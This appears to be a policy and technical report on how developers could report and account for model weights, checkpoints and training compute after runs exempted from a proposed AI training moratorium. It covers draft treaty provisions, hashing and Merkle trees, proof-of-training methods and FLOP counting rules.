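# Final reports and custody declarations for AI model weights trained under an exemption from a training moratorium

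## What must be reported when an exempted training run ends

A training moratorium, a legal ban on training AI models above a certain size, would probably allow exemptions. The authority in charge might let a run go ahead because a group of hospitals wants a large model for diagnosis, for example, or because a safety institute needs one to study. When an exempted run ends, the developer would file a final report stating how much computation the run used, how the model performed in tests, and which files the run produced. The developer would then file a custody declaration, and renew it at intervals, stating where those files are, who holds them and how many copies exist.

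The files hold the model's *weights*, also called parameters, which are the very large set of numbers that make up a current AI model. During training, a program repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Once training stops, the numbers stay fixed and determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer's data, staff or consent. The developer also saves the model's state from time to time during training. Each saved state is called a *checkpoint* and often includes the extra data needed to resume training from that point.

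The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (roughly, single additions and multiplications) that the chips perform. Two published draft treaties, from 2023 and 2025, set the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

### An example run, and the file it leaves behind

In a hypothetical case, a developer holds a permit to train a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a limit of 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). The common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts the run at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that a thousand Nvidia H100 chips need 11.7 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, the run would take a thousand chips about 74 days.

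During the 74 days of training, a regulator can inspect the building that houses the chips and monitor their power use, and an inspector who objects to how the model is developing can have the run stopped.

Then the run ends and the position changes. At two bytes per parameter the weights come to 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a one-gigabit office connection in under twenty minutes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two of them can hold the model and run it. By the price that Scher and colleagues give for 2025, two such chips cost a little over $60,000. They would serve only a few users at a time, but a small group with one bad purpose needs no more than that. The draft agreement also lets clusters of fewer than 16 H100s stay outside monitored facilities, so the surveillance that would catch the training would miss a stray copy of the result. (The arithmetic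 on the example run is simple multiplication from the draft's figures.)

A finished model should worry a regulator more than a finished chemistry experiment does. A rival who wants the chemist's product has to repeat the synthesis, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without repeating the training run.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. The order worked because one company controlled access. If outsiders had held copies of the weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have reached them, and the department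 would have had to identify them first.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No country has a moratorium on large training runs in force. Some developers voluntarily paused parts of their training during 2026, and some of their chief executives called for a slower pace. Binding rules look far off in the United States. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Trump as firmly against pacing and binding regulation. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if united they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

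Wiblin is more hopeful about narrower measures, including one that bears on custody. He thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could make the companies fix this before they train anything more powerful. Companies might well have a duty to guard their weights before there is any moratorium.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and of a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian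 state news agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected the two sides to take the dialogue forward at Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi Jinping. None of this limits training. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* describes the arrangement as confidence-building rather than arms control, with no enforcement or verification mechanism.

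Academic proposals go further than the diplomats have. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is rational for both states. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026), they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. An international AI agency could receive such reports, and PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for one.

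### How the 2025 draft would permit a large run

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, is the most developed text on the subject. It dates from November 2025 and has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body (the Treaty body) would receive declarations and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

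Under Article IV, a developer needs no approval to train a model below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. Above it, every run requires approval and is open to monitoring. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, training is prohibited. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which means further training of an existing model. The draft counts any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. The Strict Threshold is low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and the example run is slightly larger than either.

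Before a run above the Monitored Threshold begins, the state concerned sends the Treaty body a report containing all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff examine this material under supervision, with their access logged, and may request any other documents relating to the run. They also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and the developer reports each change when it makes it. American and Chinese inspectors on site at the training facility must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for modifications. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.

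The Treaty body may monitor progress during the run and can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. On request, the state provides it with checkpoints, "including the final trained model". This phrase is the draft's main provision for what comes out of a run. Because inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the facility, an annex would have to settle whether "provide" means sending the Treaty body a copy, which would also have to be guarded, or letting its staff examine the model on site.

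Paragraph 4 lets the Treaty body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, though each member of the Executive Council has a veto. A carve-out can allow a run above the Strict Threshold under the Treaty body's oversight, and can also give smaller monitored runs a presumption of approval. The reporting rules cover any run above 10^22 FLOP, so on a plain reading an exempted run follows the same procedure as any other.

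Suppose the example run obtains an exemption for medical technology. By the first day of training, the Treaty body has seen the code, the data and an estimate that the run will use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When training ends, no clause expressly requires anyone to report how much compute the run actually used, or to announce that it is over.

### A register for chips and none for weights

The rules for chips are very different. Under Article V, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Each state submits a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and updates it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections. A state that wants to move AI chips, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice and wait for the Treaty body's approval, and inspectors may watch the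 move. A broken chip counts as a working chip until the Treaty body has overseen its destruction and has a certificate confirming it.

No provision in Articles II to XV, including Article V, requires states to register model weights, count the copies, give notice of a transfer or certify a deletion. Some provisions come close. Article VII, for example, may require the operator of a monitored cluster to declare its workloads, which could reveal that a given model is running there. But these declarations would miss a copy stored on a disk, which has no workload to declare, and a copy running on two chips in an office, which is outside the monitored clusters.

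Article XIII comes closer still, because it lets the Treaty body require tests of any model from a declared run. The body's own officials run the tests, at its facilities or in monitored clusters. The declared purpose is to find out whether the thresholds and the limits on research need to change. States get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The Treaty body could therefore learn a great deal about what the example model can do without knowing how many copies the developer keeps, or in which countries.

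The enforcement articles also focus more on hardware than on weights. If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require a state to give up AI hardware. The article does not list giving up weights, though a general power to impose "additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities" might cover them. Article XII, on the use of force as a last resort, refers to seizing or destroying chip clusters.

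Withdrawal is the hardest case. Under Article XV, a departing state gives 12 months' notice and helps ensure that it cannot train or deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds. It does this by removing or disabling its covered chip clusters and its "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), for which the draft's example is chipmaking equipment. If the example run took place in the departing state, the state would lose its large clusters but might well keep the 140-gigabyte file, unless "assets" is read broadly enough to include it. It might well also keep groups of chips too small for Article V to cover, even though two of those chips are enough to run the model.

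Even the preparatory steps in the draft's appendix do not require countries to report where the weights are. Scher and colleagues sketch a stage in which the United States and China exchange annual confidential disclosures about "high-consequence AI systems". The disclosures would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on and the location of data centres. They would sensibly exclude the weights themselves.

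The omission follows from the agreement's strategy. Scher and colleagues argue that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, in which case there would be no copies of one to count. Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments must control the running of models as well as the training, and they expect such controls to be much more invasive. MIRI's *Summary* adds that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which is why the agreement works mainly through hardware. Scher and colleagues put the number of older models above 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Many of these have been published openly, and the draft accepts that people will go on using them.

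Carve-outs weaken this reasoning because some exempted runs would leave behind weights that governments have good reason to track. Paragraph 4 covers only activities that the Director-General deems safe, and a narrow model, such as one for steering cars, seems to be of little use to someone who wants to build a weapon. But the Director-General decides before the run, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. Some carve-outs are also broad. A run for "safety evaluations" might produce a general model whose dangers the researchers want to study.

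The Treaty body could probably introduce a final report without amending the agreement. It can already request further documents about a run, and Article XIV lets it change methods of implementation, subject to veto. A custody declaration would more likely need an amendment by consensus of the Executive Council, because it would bind the developer for years after training has stopped, which is hard to justify as a detail of a rule about training.

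The earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP. It goes further than MIRI's draft by covering possession and transfer, which are the concerns of a custody regime. However, it has no procedure for exemptions, so there would be no permitted runs to report on. The only inventory it requires is of large concentrations of advanced chips, whose amount and location states must report. It leaves states to devise enforcement measures, including any way to find out who possesses a prohibited model.

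### What the two documents would contain

No published draft contains a final report or a custody declaration. The lists in the table are this report's own construction. They include the kinds of details that Article V requires for chips, adapted to weights, and what an inspector would need to compare a finished run with its permit.

| Document | Item | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Final report, filed once | Permit number, start date and end date | Ties the run to its permission and closes the permit |
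| | Total compute used | Allows comparison with the approved ceiling |
| | Changes to code, data or method during the run | Allows comparison with the changes approved in advance |
| | Results of the final tests | Shows whether the forecast behind the exemption was right |
| | Identity of the final weights and of every checkpoint kept | Lets an inspector recognise the files later |
| Custody declaration, renewed | Site and responsible holder of every copy | Gives inspectors a place to look and someone to ask |
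| | Number of stored copies and of running copies | Exposes unexplained changes between declarations |
| | Transfers and deletions since the last declaration | Explains the legitimate changes |
| | Models made from the declared weights | Keeps descendants of the model in view |
| | Known or suspected theft or loss | Starts a search while it may still help |

A stored copy is on disk or tape, while a running copy is in the memory of chips serving the model. Under the MIRI draft, states report to the Treaty body, so a developer would presumably file with its own government, which would pass the document on. The chip register's 90-day interval is an obvious starting point for the custody declaration, though weights can move much faster than chips.

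The simplest use of a final report is to check the run against its permit. The example run used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of an allowed 7 × 10^24, so it stayed within its limit. The remaining 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP is seven times what the draft allows for post-training an older model. If the permit stayed open, the developer could use that compute to make the model more capable after the official tests. A final report with an end date would prevent this, provided that the permit lapses when the report is filed.

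Custody declarations serve mainly to detect diversion, a term from nuclear safeguards for moving declared material to an undeclared use. Suppose the developer of the example run declares six stored copies at two sites in March and five in June, with no deletion on record. The Treaty body can then ask the developer what happened to the sixth copy. Theft of weights is harder to detect this way than theft of nuclear material or chips, because a thief can copy the weights and leave all six declared copies in place. Custody declarations are therefore more likely to reveal poor bookkeeping or clumsy lies than careful theft.

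Final reports and custody declarations may still help after a theft. Suppose that two years later the police find a large model on a criminal group's server. An investigator computes a hash of the file, a short string that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the hashes in the final reports. A match identifies the run that produced the model, and the custody declarations then list the sites and people who had it. The investigator cannot tell from the hash which copy leaked, since all exact copies have the same hash. There will be no match if the group has altered the file at all, or if the file is a checkpoint that the developer never listed.

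## Which files count as the model

The rules for a final report must state which files the developer has to list. A training run usually leaves dozens of files, although "the resulting weights" sounds like only one.

Suppose the developer of the example run saves 60 checkpoints during the 74 days. The last one holds the *base model*, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. The developer then trains the base model further, on much less data, to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It may also make a version that follows instructions and refuses nothing, to find out what the model can do. To save memory, the developer makes *quantized* copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. For particular tasks it may train *adapters*, small files of extra numbers that adjust the model's behaviour without changing its original weights.

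| File from the example run | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, weights only | 2 | 140 GB |
| Version with safety training | 2 | 140 GB |
| Version without safety training | 2 | 140 GB |
| 4-bit copy of any of these | about 0.6 | about 44 GB |
| Adapter with 200 million numbers | – | 0.4 GB |
| One full checkpoint | 14 | 980 GB |
| All 60 full checkpoints | 14 | about 59 TB |

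The file sizes for the hypothetical training run are calculated by multiplication. The size of the 4-bit copy is scaled from *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model with a 4-bit file of 4.4 GB. At 44 GB, the 4-bit copy of the example model would fit on one H100 chip instead of two.

A full checkpoint is seven times the size of the weights because it also includes the data needed to resume training. With common settings, it stores four numbers for each parameter: the 2-byte weight, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages that help determine how much the next update changes the weight. Three 20-terabyte hard disks would still hold all 60 checkpoints.

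The final report should list the version without safety training separately. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that regulators could require safety training for any model that would otherwise pose a severe accident risk. But safety training starts from a model that lacks it, and the earlier file stays on the disk until someone deletes it. A developer could obey such a rule and declare the safer version, but also keep a file of the same size that will answer any request.

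### How a hash works

The most widely used hash function for this purpose is SHA-256. It divides the file into 64-byte blocks, about 2.2 billion of them for a 140 GB file. It starts from a fixed 32-byte value and mixes in the first block through a set series of shifts, additions and logical operations, which gives a new 32-byte value. It then mixes the second block into that value, and so on to the end of the file. The last value is the hash, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs SHA-256 on the same file gets the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to the weights.

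A developer can put the model's hash in the final report without showing anyone the model. When inspectors later want to test the model, they can use the hash to check that the file they receive is the declared one, so the developer cannot substitute a weaker model.

A matching hash does not show that the file came from the permitted run, or even that it contains a working model. A developer could declare the hash of 140 GB of junk data. To rule this out, someone has to load the hashed file and test it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that one of the main difficulties in evaluating another country's AI is making sure the evaluators have the correct model. They suggest running the evaluation inside protected hardware that can confirm the code and weights are the same as those used in training or deployment.

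The inspectors need some small files besides the weights. These include the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model takes as input, and the settings that describe the model's structure. If the developer hashes only the weights, it could hand over the right weights with the wrong tokenizer, and the model would perform badly in the test.

### Four ways to break the match

If someone added a tiny amount to one of the example model's 70 billion numbers, no user would notice, but the hash would be completely different.

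Storing the model at lower precision changes nearly every byte, so the copy's hash would differ from the original's as much as an unrelated model's would. *modelDNA* describes a tool that instead compares samples of weights from two models. It gave a 4-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B a similarity score of 0.998 with the full-precision original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

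A hash can fail to match even when every weight is the same. Developers often split a large model across several files for convenience, and a model split into thirty files would have thirty hashes, none matching the declared one. Converting a model to another format can also reorder its contents. *modelDNA* notes that the usual converter to GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, rearranges some rows of weights in Llama-family models.

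An adapter adds corrections to some of the model's weights each time the model runs. The developer can instead add the corrections once and save the result as a new 140 GB file. The merged file behaves like the base model with the adapter attached, apart from small rounding differences, but its hash matches neither the base model's nor the adapter's. If the adapter was only for summarising medical notes, the merged model may behave almost exactly like the base model on everything else.

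A hash identifies a file, not a model. Honest developers' routine conversions therefore look like undeclared models, and a dishonest developer can make a trivial edit so that a file no longer matches its declared hash.

### A fixed format and a list of conversions

The Treaty body could prescribe a format for hashing. The developer would put the weights in a set order and at a set precision, ignore the boundaries between files, and hash the result. Inspectors would do the same with any files they found. This takes little effort and would identify copies that had been split or reordered, but not copies with an altered weight, a merged adapter or lower precision, because their numbers are different.

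The developer could file a list of declared conversions for those changes. Each entry would give the hash of the source, the hash of the result, and everything needed to turn the source into the result. An inspector could repeat the conversion and check whether the result has the declared hash.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None disclosed a full record from which an outsider could repeat the conversion, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the software environment used to make the file. That environment matters because quantization runs a small numerical search for the best scale for each block of weights, and different compilers round differently during the search.

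Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they added one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five on Arm processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A developer under a custody regime controls its own conversions and could record these details as it makes them, so the remedy looks practical for honest declarations.

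Accepting near matches would be riskier. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could tamper with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 140 million in the example model, and hide the changes among ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical test did not detect a small edit aimed at the right part of the network.

Some researchers have tried to design hashes that survive small changes. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) describes a hash computed from the largest weights, which matter most to a model's performance, but the method is for image-recognition networks, not large language models. No list of conversions will include a copy that a thief makes. To identify such a copy, investigators would have to test whether it descends from the original model by comparing weights or behaviour rather than hashes.

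### One hash for sixty checkpoints

A final report can identify the exact contents of 60 checkpoints with a single hash if the developer builds a *Merkle tree*. The developer hashes each checkpoint, then joins the hashes of checkpoints 1 and 2 and hashes the pair, does the same with 3 and 4, and so on. Repeating this pairing reduces the 60 hashes to 30, then 15, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, with any odd one out moving up unpaired. The last hash, called the *root*, would change if a single bit changed in any checkpoint.

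To let inspectors check checkpoint 37, the developer gives them that file and the neighbouring hash at each level, at most six hashes (192 bytes). The inspectors hash the file, combine the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, and compare the last result with the root in the final report. They don't need to see the other 59 files.

The tree covers only the checkpoints that the developer put into it. A developer who files the root months after the run has also had months to fabricate a convincing series of checkpoints. Filing each hash when the checkpoint is saved gives the developer much less opportunity to do this.

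### Tying the files to the training

Even a complete set of hashes does not prove that the declared files came from the declared run. A developer might train a model on forbidden data and present it as the product of the permitted run.

In 2023, Shavit proposed a way to check this. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and record a hash of it. The moments have to be random, or the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand. The developer would also keep a *training transcript* containing the data, settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would later ask for the transcript behind a recorded hash, retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result. In Shavit's worked example, each chip records one snapshot every ten days on average, and the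 run's thousand chips would record about 7,400 in total.

The plan needs a reliable way to judge transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked on this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, calling it *proof-of-training-data*. In their scheme, the developer first hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data would change both, so a cheating developer cannot easily work backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset.

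Choi and colleagues also found that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. Inspectors can test each checkpoint for this effect. The researchers estimate that the tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute. On a small language model with 124 million parameters, the tests exposed faked checkpoints and missing data. They could not detect extra data, because inspectors do not know which passages to try. Retraining a stretch of the run can reveal extra data, but a developer who adds a modest amount in a few places would probably escape detection. The method also fails for reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist before training starts. This gap is serious because developers often use reinforcement learning for the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse requests.

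An honest re-run of training ends with slightly different weights, because computers round nearly every sum and chips add numbers in different orders. Inspectors who check weights by retraining must therefore allow some error, and a forger can pass inspection by staying within that margin. The idea of checking training by partial re-runs goes back to *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to show that someone had done the work of training a model. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) claimed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could forge the evidence with much less work than training takes.

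In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that inspectors could stop Zhang's main attack by comparing checkpoints at shorter intervals. They then built forgeries that needed less computation and worked under more settings. Inspectors saved effort by re-running only the largest updates, which let a forger steer them towards the honest ones. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training works. Choi and colleagues respond to the known forgeries by fixing the starting weights and data order, but they do not claim a proof either. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) still listed detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem.

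Two projects from September 2026 address the rounding problem and the cost. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with every sum in a fixed order, so that anyone can repeat a training step on quite different hardware and get exactly the same bits. They recorded a hash at every step and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Because there are no rounding differences to allow for, anyone who checks a step can detect a forgery in it. But training was about five times slower than with ordinary software, so the example run would take a year instead of 74 days.

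The other project, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), adds much less overhead. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at each step in a signed chain, and repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, while training continues. This added at most 19% to the training time for models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it reliably caught extra data where Choi's statistical tests did not. However, the practical version relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machines that the developer supposedly cannot alter or imitate. A company might well fail to break it, but I would not count on a government failing, so inspectors would want to control the machine that does the signing.

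In principle, a developer could avoid re-runs with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate. It treats adapters as the natural place to start because the large model stays fixed. Liu and Sharma consider such methods usually too slow for full training runs. They cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, and the example model is 7,000 times larger. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method that requires less computation because it proves only that the declared weights reach a claimed score on chosen text. That would expose a file of junk, but it would not show what data went into the model.

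### Whether to keep the checkpoints

Most of these checks require the full 980 GB versions of old checkpoints, because retraining from the weights alone would diverge from the original run. However, keeping each checkpoint also creates a risk that it will be stolen.

The case for keeping the files depends on three assumptions. The first is that developers may lie about a run and that re-running parts of it is the best available way to find out. The second is that the tests will improve. Shavit points out that inspectors could build up a private collection of tests, much as nuclear inspectors keep some of their methods secret, and a developer cannot prepare for a test that nobody has devised yet. The third is that a data centre can guard the files. Scher and Thiergart think strong security against weights leaving a data centre is promising, but they say most verification methods still need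 years of development.

People who favor destroying the checkpoints worry more about theft than about false reports. A thief who took checkpoint 50 of the example run would have a model trained with about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3 used, and could continue training it past the approved limit. None of the 60 checkpoints has had any safety training. If a skilled forger can fool the re-runs, the developer is guarding 59 TB of dangerous files to make only a weak test possible.

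How much the re-runs would achieve depends on how many inspectors can do. The 60 checkpoints divide the example run into 60 stretches of about 10^23 FLOP, each a little over a day's work for a thousand chips. If the developer cheated in 12 stretches and inspectors re-ran six at random, they would have about a 75% chance of picking at least one of the 12. If it cheated in only one, the chance would be 10%. Six re-runs would use a tenth of the compute of the original training, and each would use about ten times the compute at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. Saving 600 checkpoints would reduce the compute needed to check each stretch but would take 590 TB of storage. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen stretch on its own machines, saving checkpoints at closer intervals, until the pieces are small enough for the inspectors to check.

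The danger of keeping checkpoints also depends on what happens to the final model. If the developer has to store the base model at the same site, destroying the older checkpoints reduces the risk less, because a thief could take the base model instead. If the developer publishes the version with safety training and deletes the base model, the old checkpoints may be the only dangerous files left.

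A sensible rule would have inspectors do their re-runs during training and let the developer delete each batch of checkpoints once it has passed. Liu and Sharma's system works much like this, discarding the saved state of any step it does not select for checking. The Treaty body would lose the chance to apply better tests later, and without proof of erasure it would have to trust the developer's claim to have deleted the checkpoints. The final report should keep the hashes of the deleted checkpoints, because a copy made before deletion may still be found.

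## The final compute figure

The compute figure in the final report is the total number of floating-point operations used in the run. Two honest developers could report very different totals for the same run if one included training steps lost in crashes, earlier trial runs and the compute used to generate some of the training text with another model, while the other left all of these out. The Treaty body can compare the figure with the permit only if the report and the permit follow the same counting rule.

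Article II of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission's more detailed *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They interpret the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

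| Use of compute | Scher and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that lead to the final weights | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Steps lost in a crash and repeated | Probably counts | Probably does not count |
| Small trial runs | Large-scale searches for good settings count | Does not count if only people learn from them |
| Another model writing training data | No rule | Counts, unless the data is public |
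| Training that other model | No rule | Does not count |
| Testing the finished model | No rule | Does not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Probably counts | Does not count |

The entries with "probably" are inferences from each text's general definition.

### Hard cases at the edge of the run

After a crash, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. If the example run saves its 60 checkpoints at even intervals, one crash can waste up to 10^23 FLOP, ten times the Monitored Threshold. A final report should include the wasted steps even though they contributed nothing to the final weights. Otherwise a developer could train a second model, keep it, and record the time as a crash.

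Small trial runs can also add up to a large total. Suppose the developer tests its settings on 20 small models, each with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens. Each trial uses about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too little to need approval under the draft treaty. Together they use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12 times the Monitored Threshold. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more deliberate version, in which a developer declares the parts of one large run as several unrelated runs.

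In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the example model writes 200 billion tokens of answers and trains on all of them. The training takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the writing another 2.8 × 10^22, for a total of 1.12 × 10^23. This exceeds the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, so the stage is legal only if the writing doesn't count. The draft lists reinforcement learning as a whole, so the natural reading is that both count.

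The largest additions to the compute figure come from training data written by another model. If a *teacher model* with 400 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion of the example run's 15 trillion tokens, that would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would rise to 7.9 × 10^24, over the run's limit of 7 × 10^24. If the developer kept only one in ten of the tokens the teacher wrote, writing them all would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the run itself. The Commission counts discarded data but exempts publicly accessible data, so a developer could take the whole amount off its figure by publishing the dataset.

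The teacher's own training might have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission leaves this out, which is reasonable for a total, since one teacher may serve dozens of students and the same training would otherwise be counted for each. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns of FLOP "laundering", in which a developer hides the results of an earlier or parallel workload inside data from outside. To address this, the final report could list the main training, post-training, lost steps, trial runs and data generation separately. It would also name any teacher model and state its training compute without adding that to the total.

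### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method starts from the model's design and uses the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the example run. For each token, the model makes its prediction using roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds the other four. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) also treats this ratio as standard.

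A token counts each time it passes through the model. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer passed 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

The Commission recommends the formula only for some large *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the same text. If the example model has 80 layers of width 8,192 and processes 8,192 tokens at a time, a common design for its size, the omitted work adds about 8% to the formula's result. A final report should count the operations from the actual design, but the calculations here use the simple formula.

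The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The earlier figure of 74 days for the example run assumed a thousand H100s using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed. Suppose the developer instead uses 4,096 H100s with 16-bit numbers, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second each, and achieves 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and finishes the run in 45 days.

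Utilisation is the weak point of this method. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation for one model trained for 370,000 H100-hours and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40%, the result would have been 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two texts also treat number formats differently. The Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. They give no conversion rate, but their measure of chip capacity weights each operation by its number of bits, which would make a 32-bit operation worth two 16-bit ones. On that basis, the example run would count as 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in an 8-bit or 16-bit format and 12.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a 32-bit format. A developer could therefore halve its figure by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, but going below 16 bits would not reduce it further.

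Chips often perform more operations than the formula based on the model's design predicts. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the developer recalculated all the intermediate results once in the example run, the chips would do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 8.4 × 10^24 in all. The draft treaty defines FLOP by the operations done, so a literal reading would put this run over its limit, although the finished model would be the same. The permit should state which number it limits, and the final report should give both.

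### Seven extra days

Suppose site records show 52 days of use for a run that should have taken 45. At the run's normal speed, the extra seven days amount to 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly the Strict Threshold and 98 times the Monitored Threshold. If the developer used those days to train the declared model further, the total would be about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. If it used them on another model in an 8-bit format at half of peak speed, it could have performed 2.45 × 10^24 FLOP.

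There may be innocent explanations. An honest developer's account of the 52 days might look like this invented one:

| Use of the cluster | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that led to the base model | 45 | 6.30 × 10^24 |
| Steps lost in eight crashes | 3 | 0.42 × 10^24 |
| Safety training | 0.5 | 0.07 × 10^24 |
| Final tests of the model | 1.5 | – |
| Stress tests of repaired chips | 1 | – |
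| No explanation | 1 | up to 0.14 × 10^24 |

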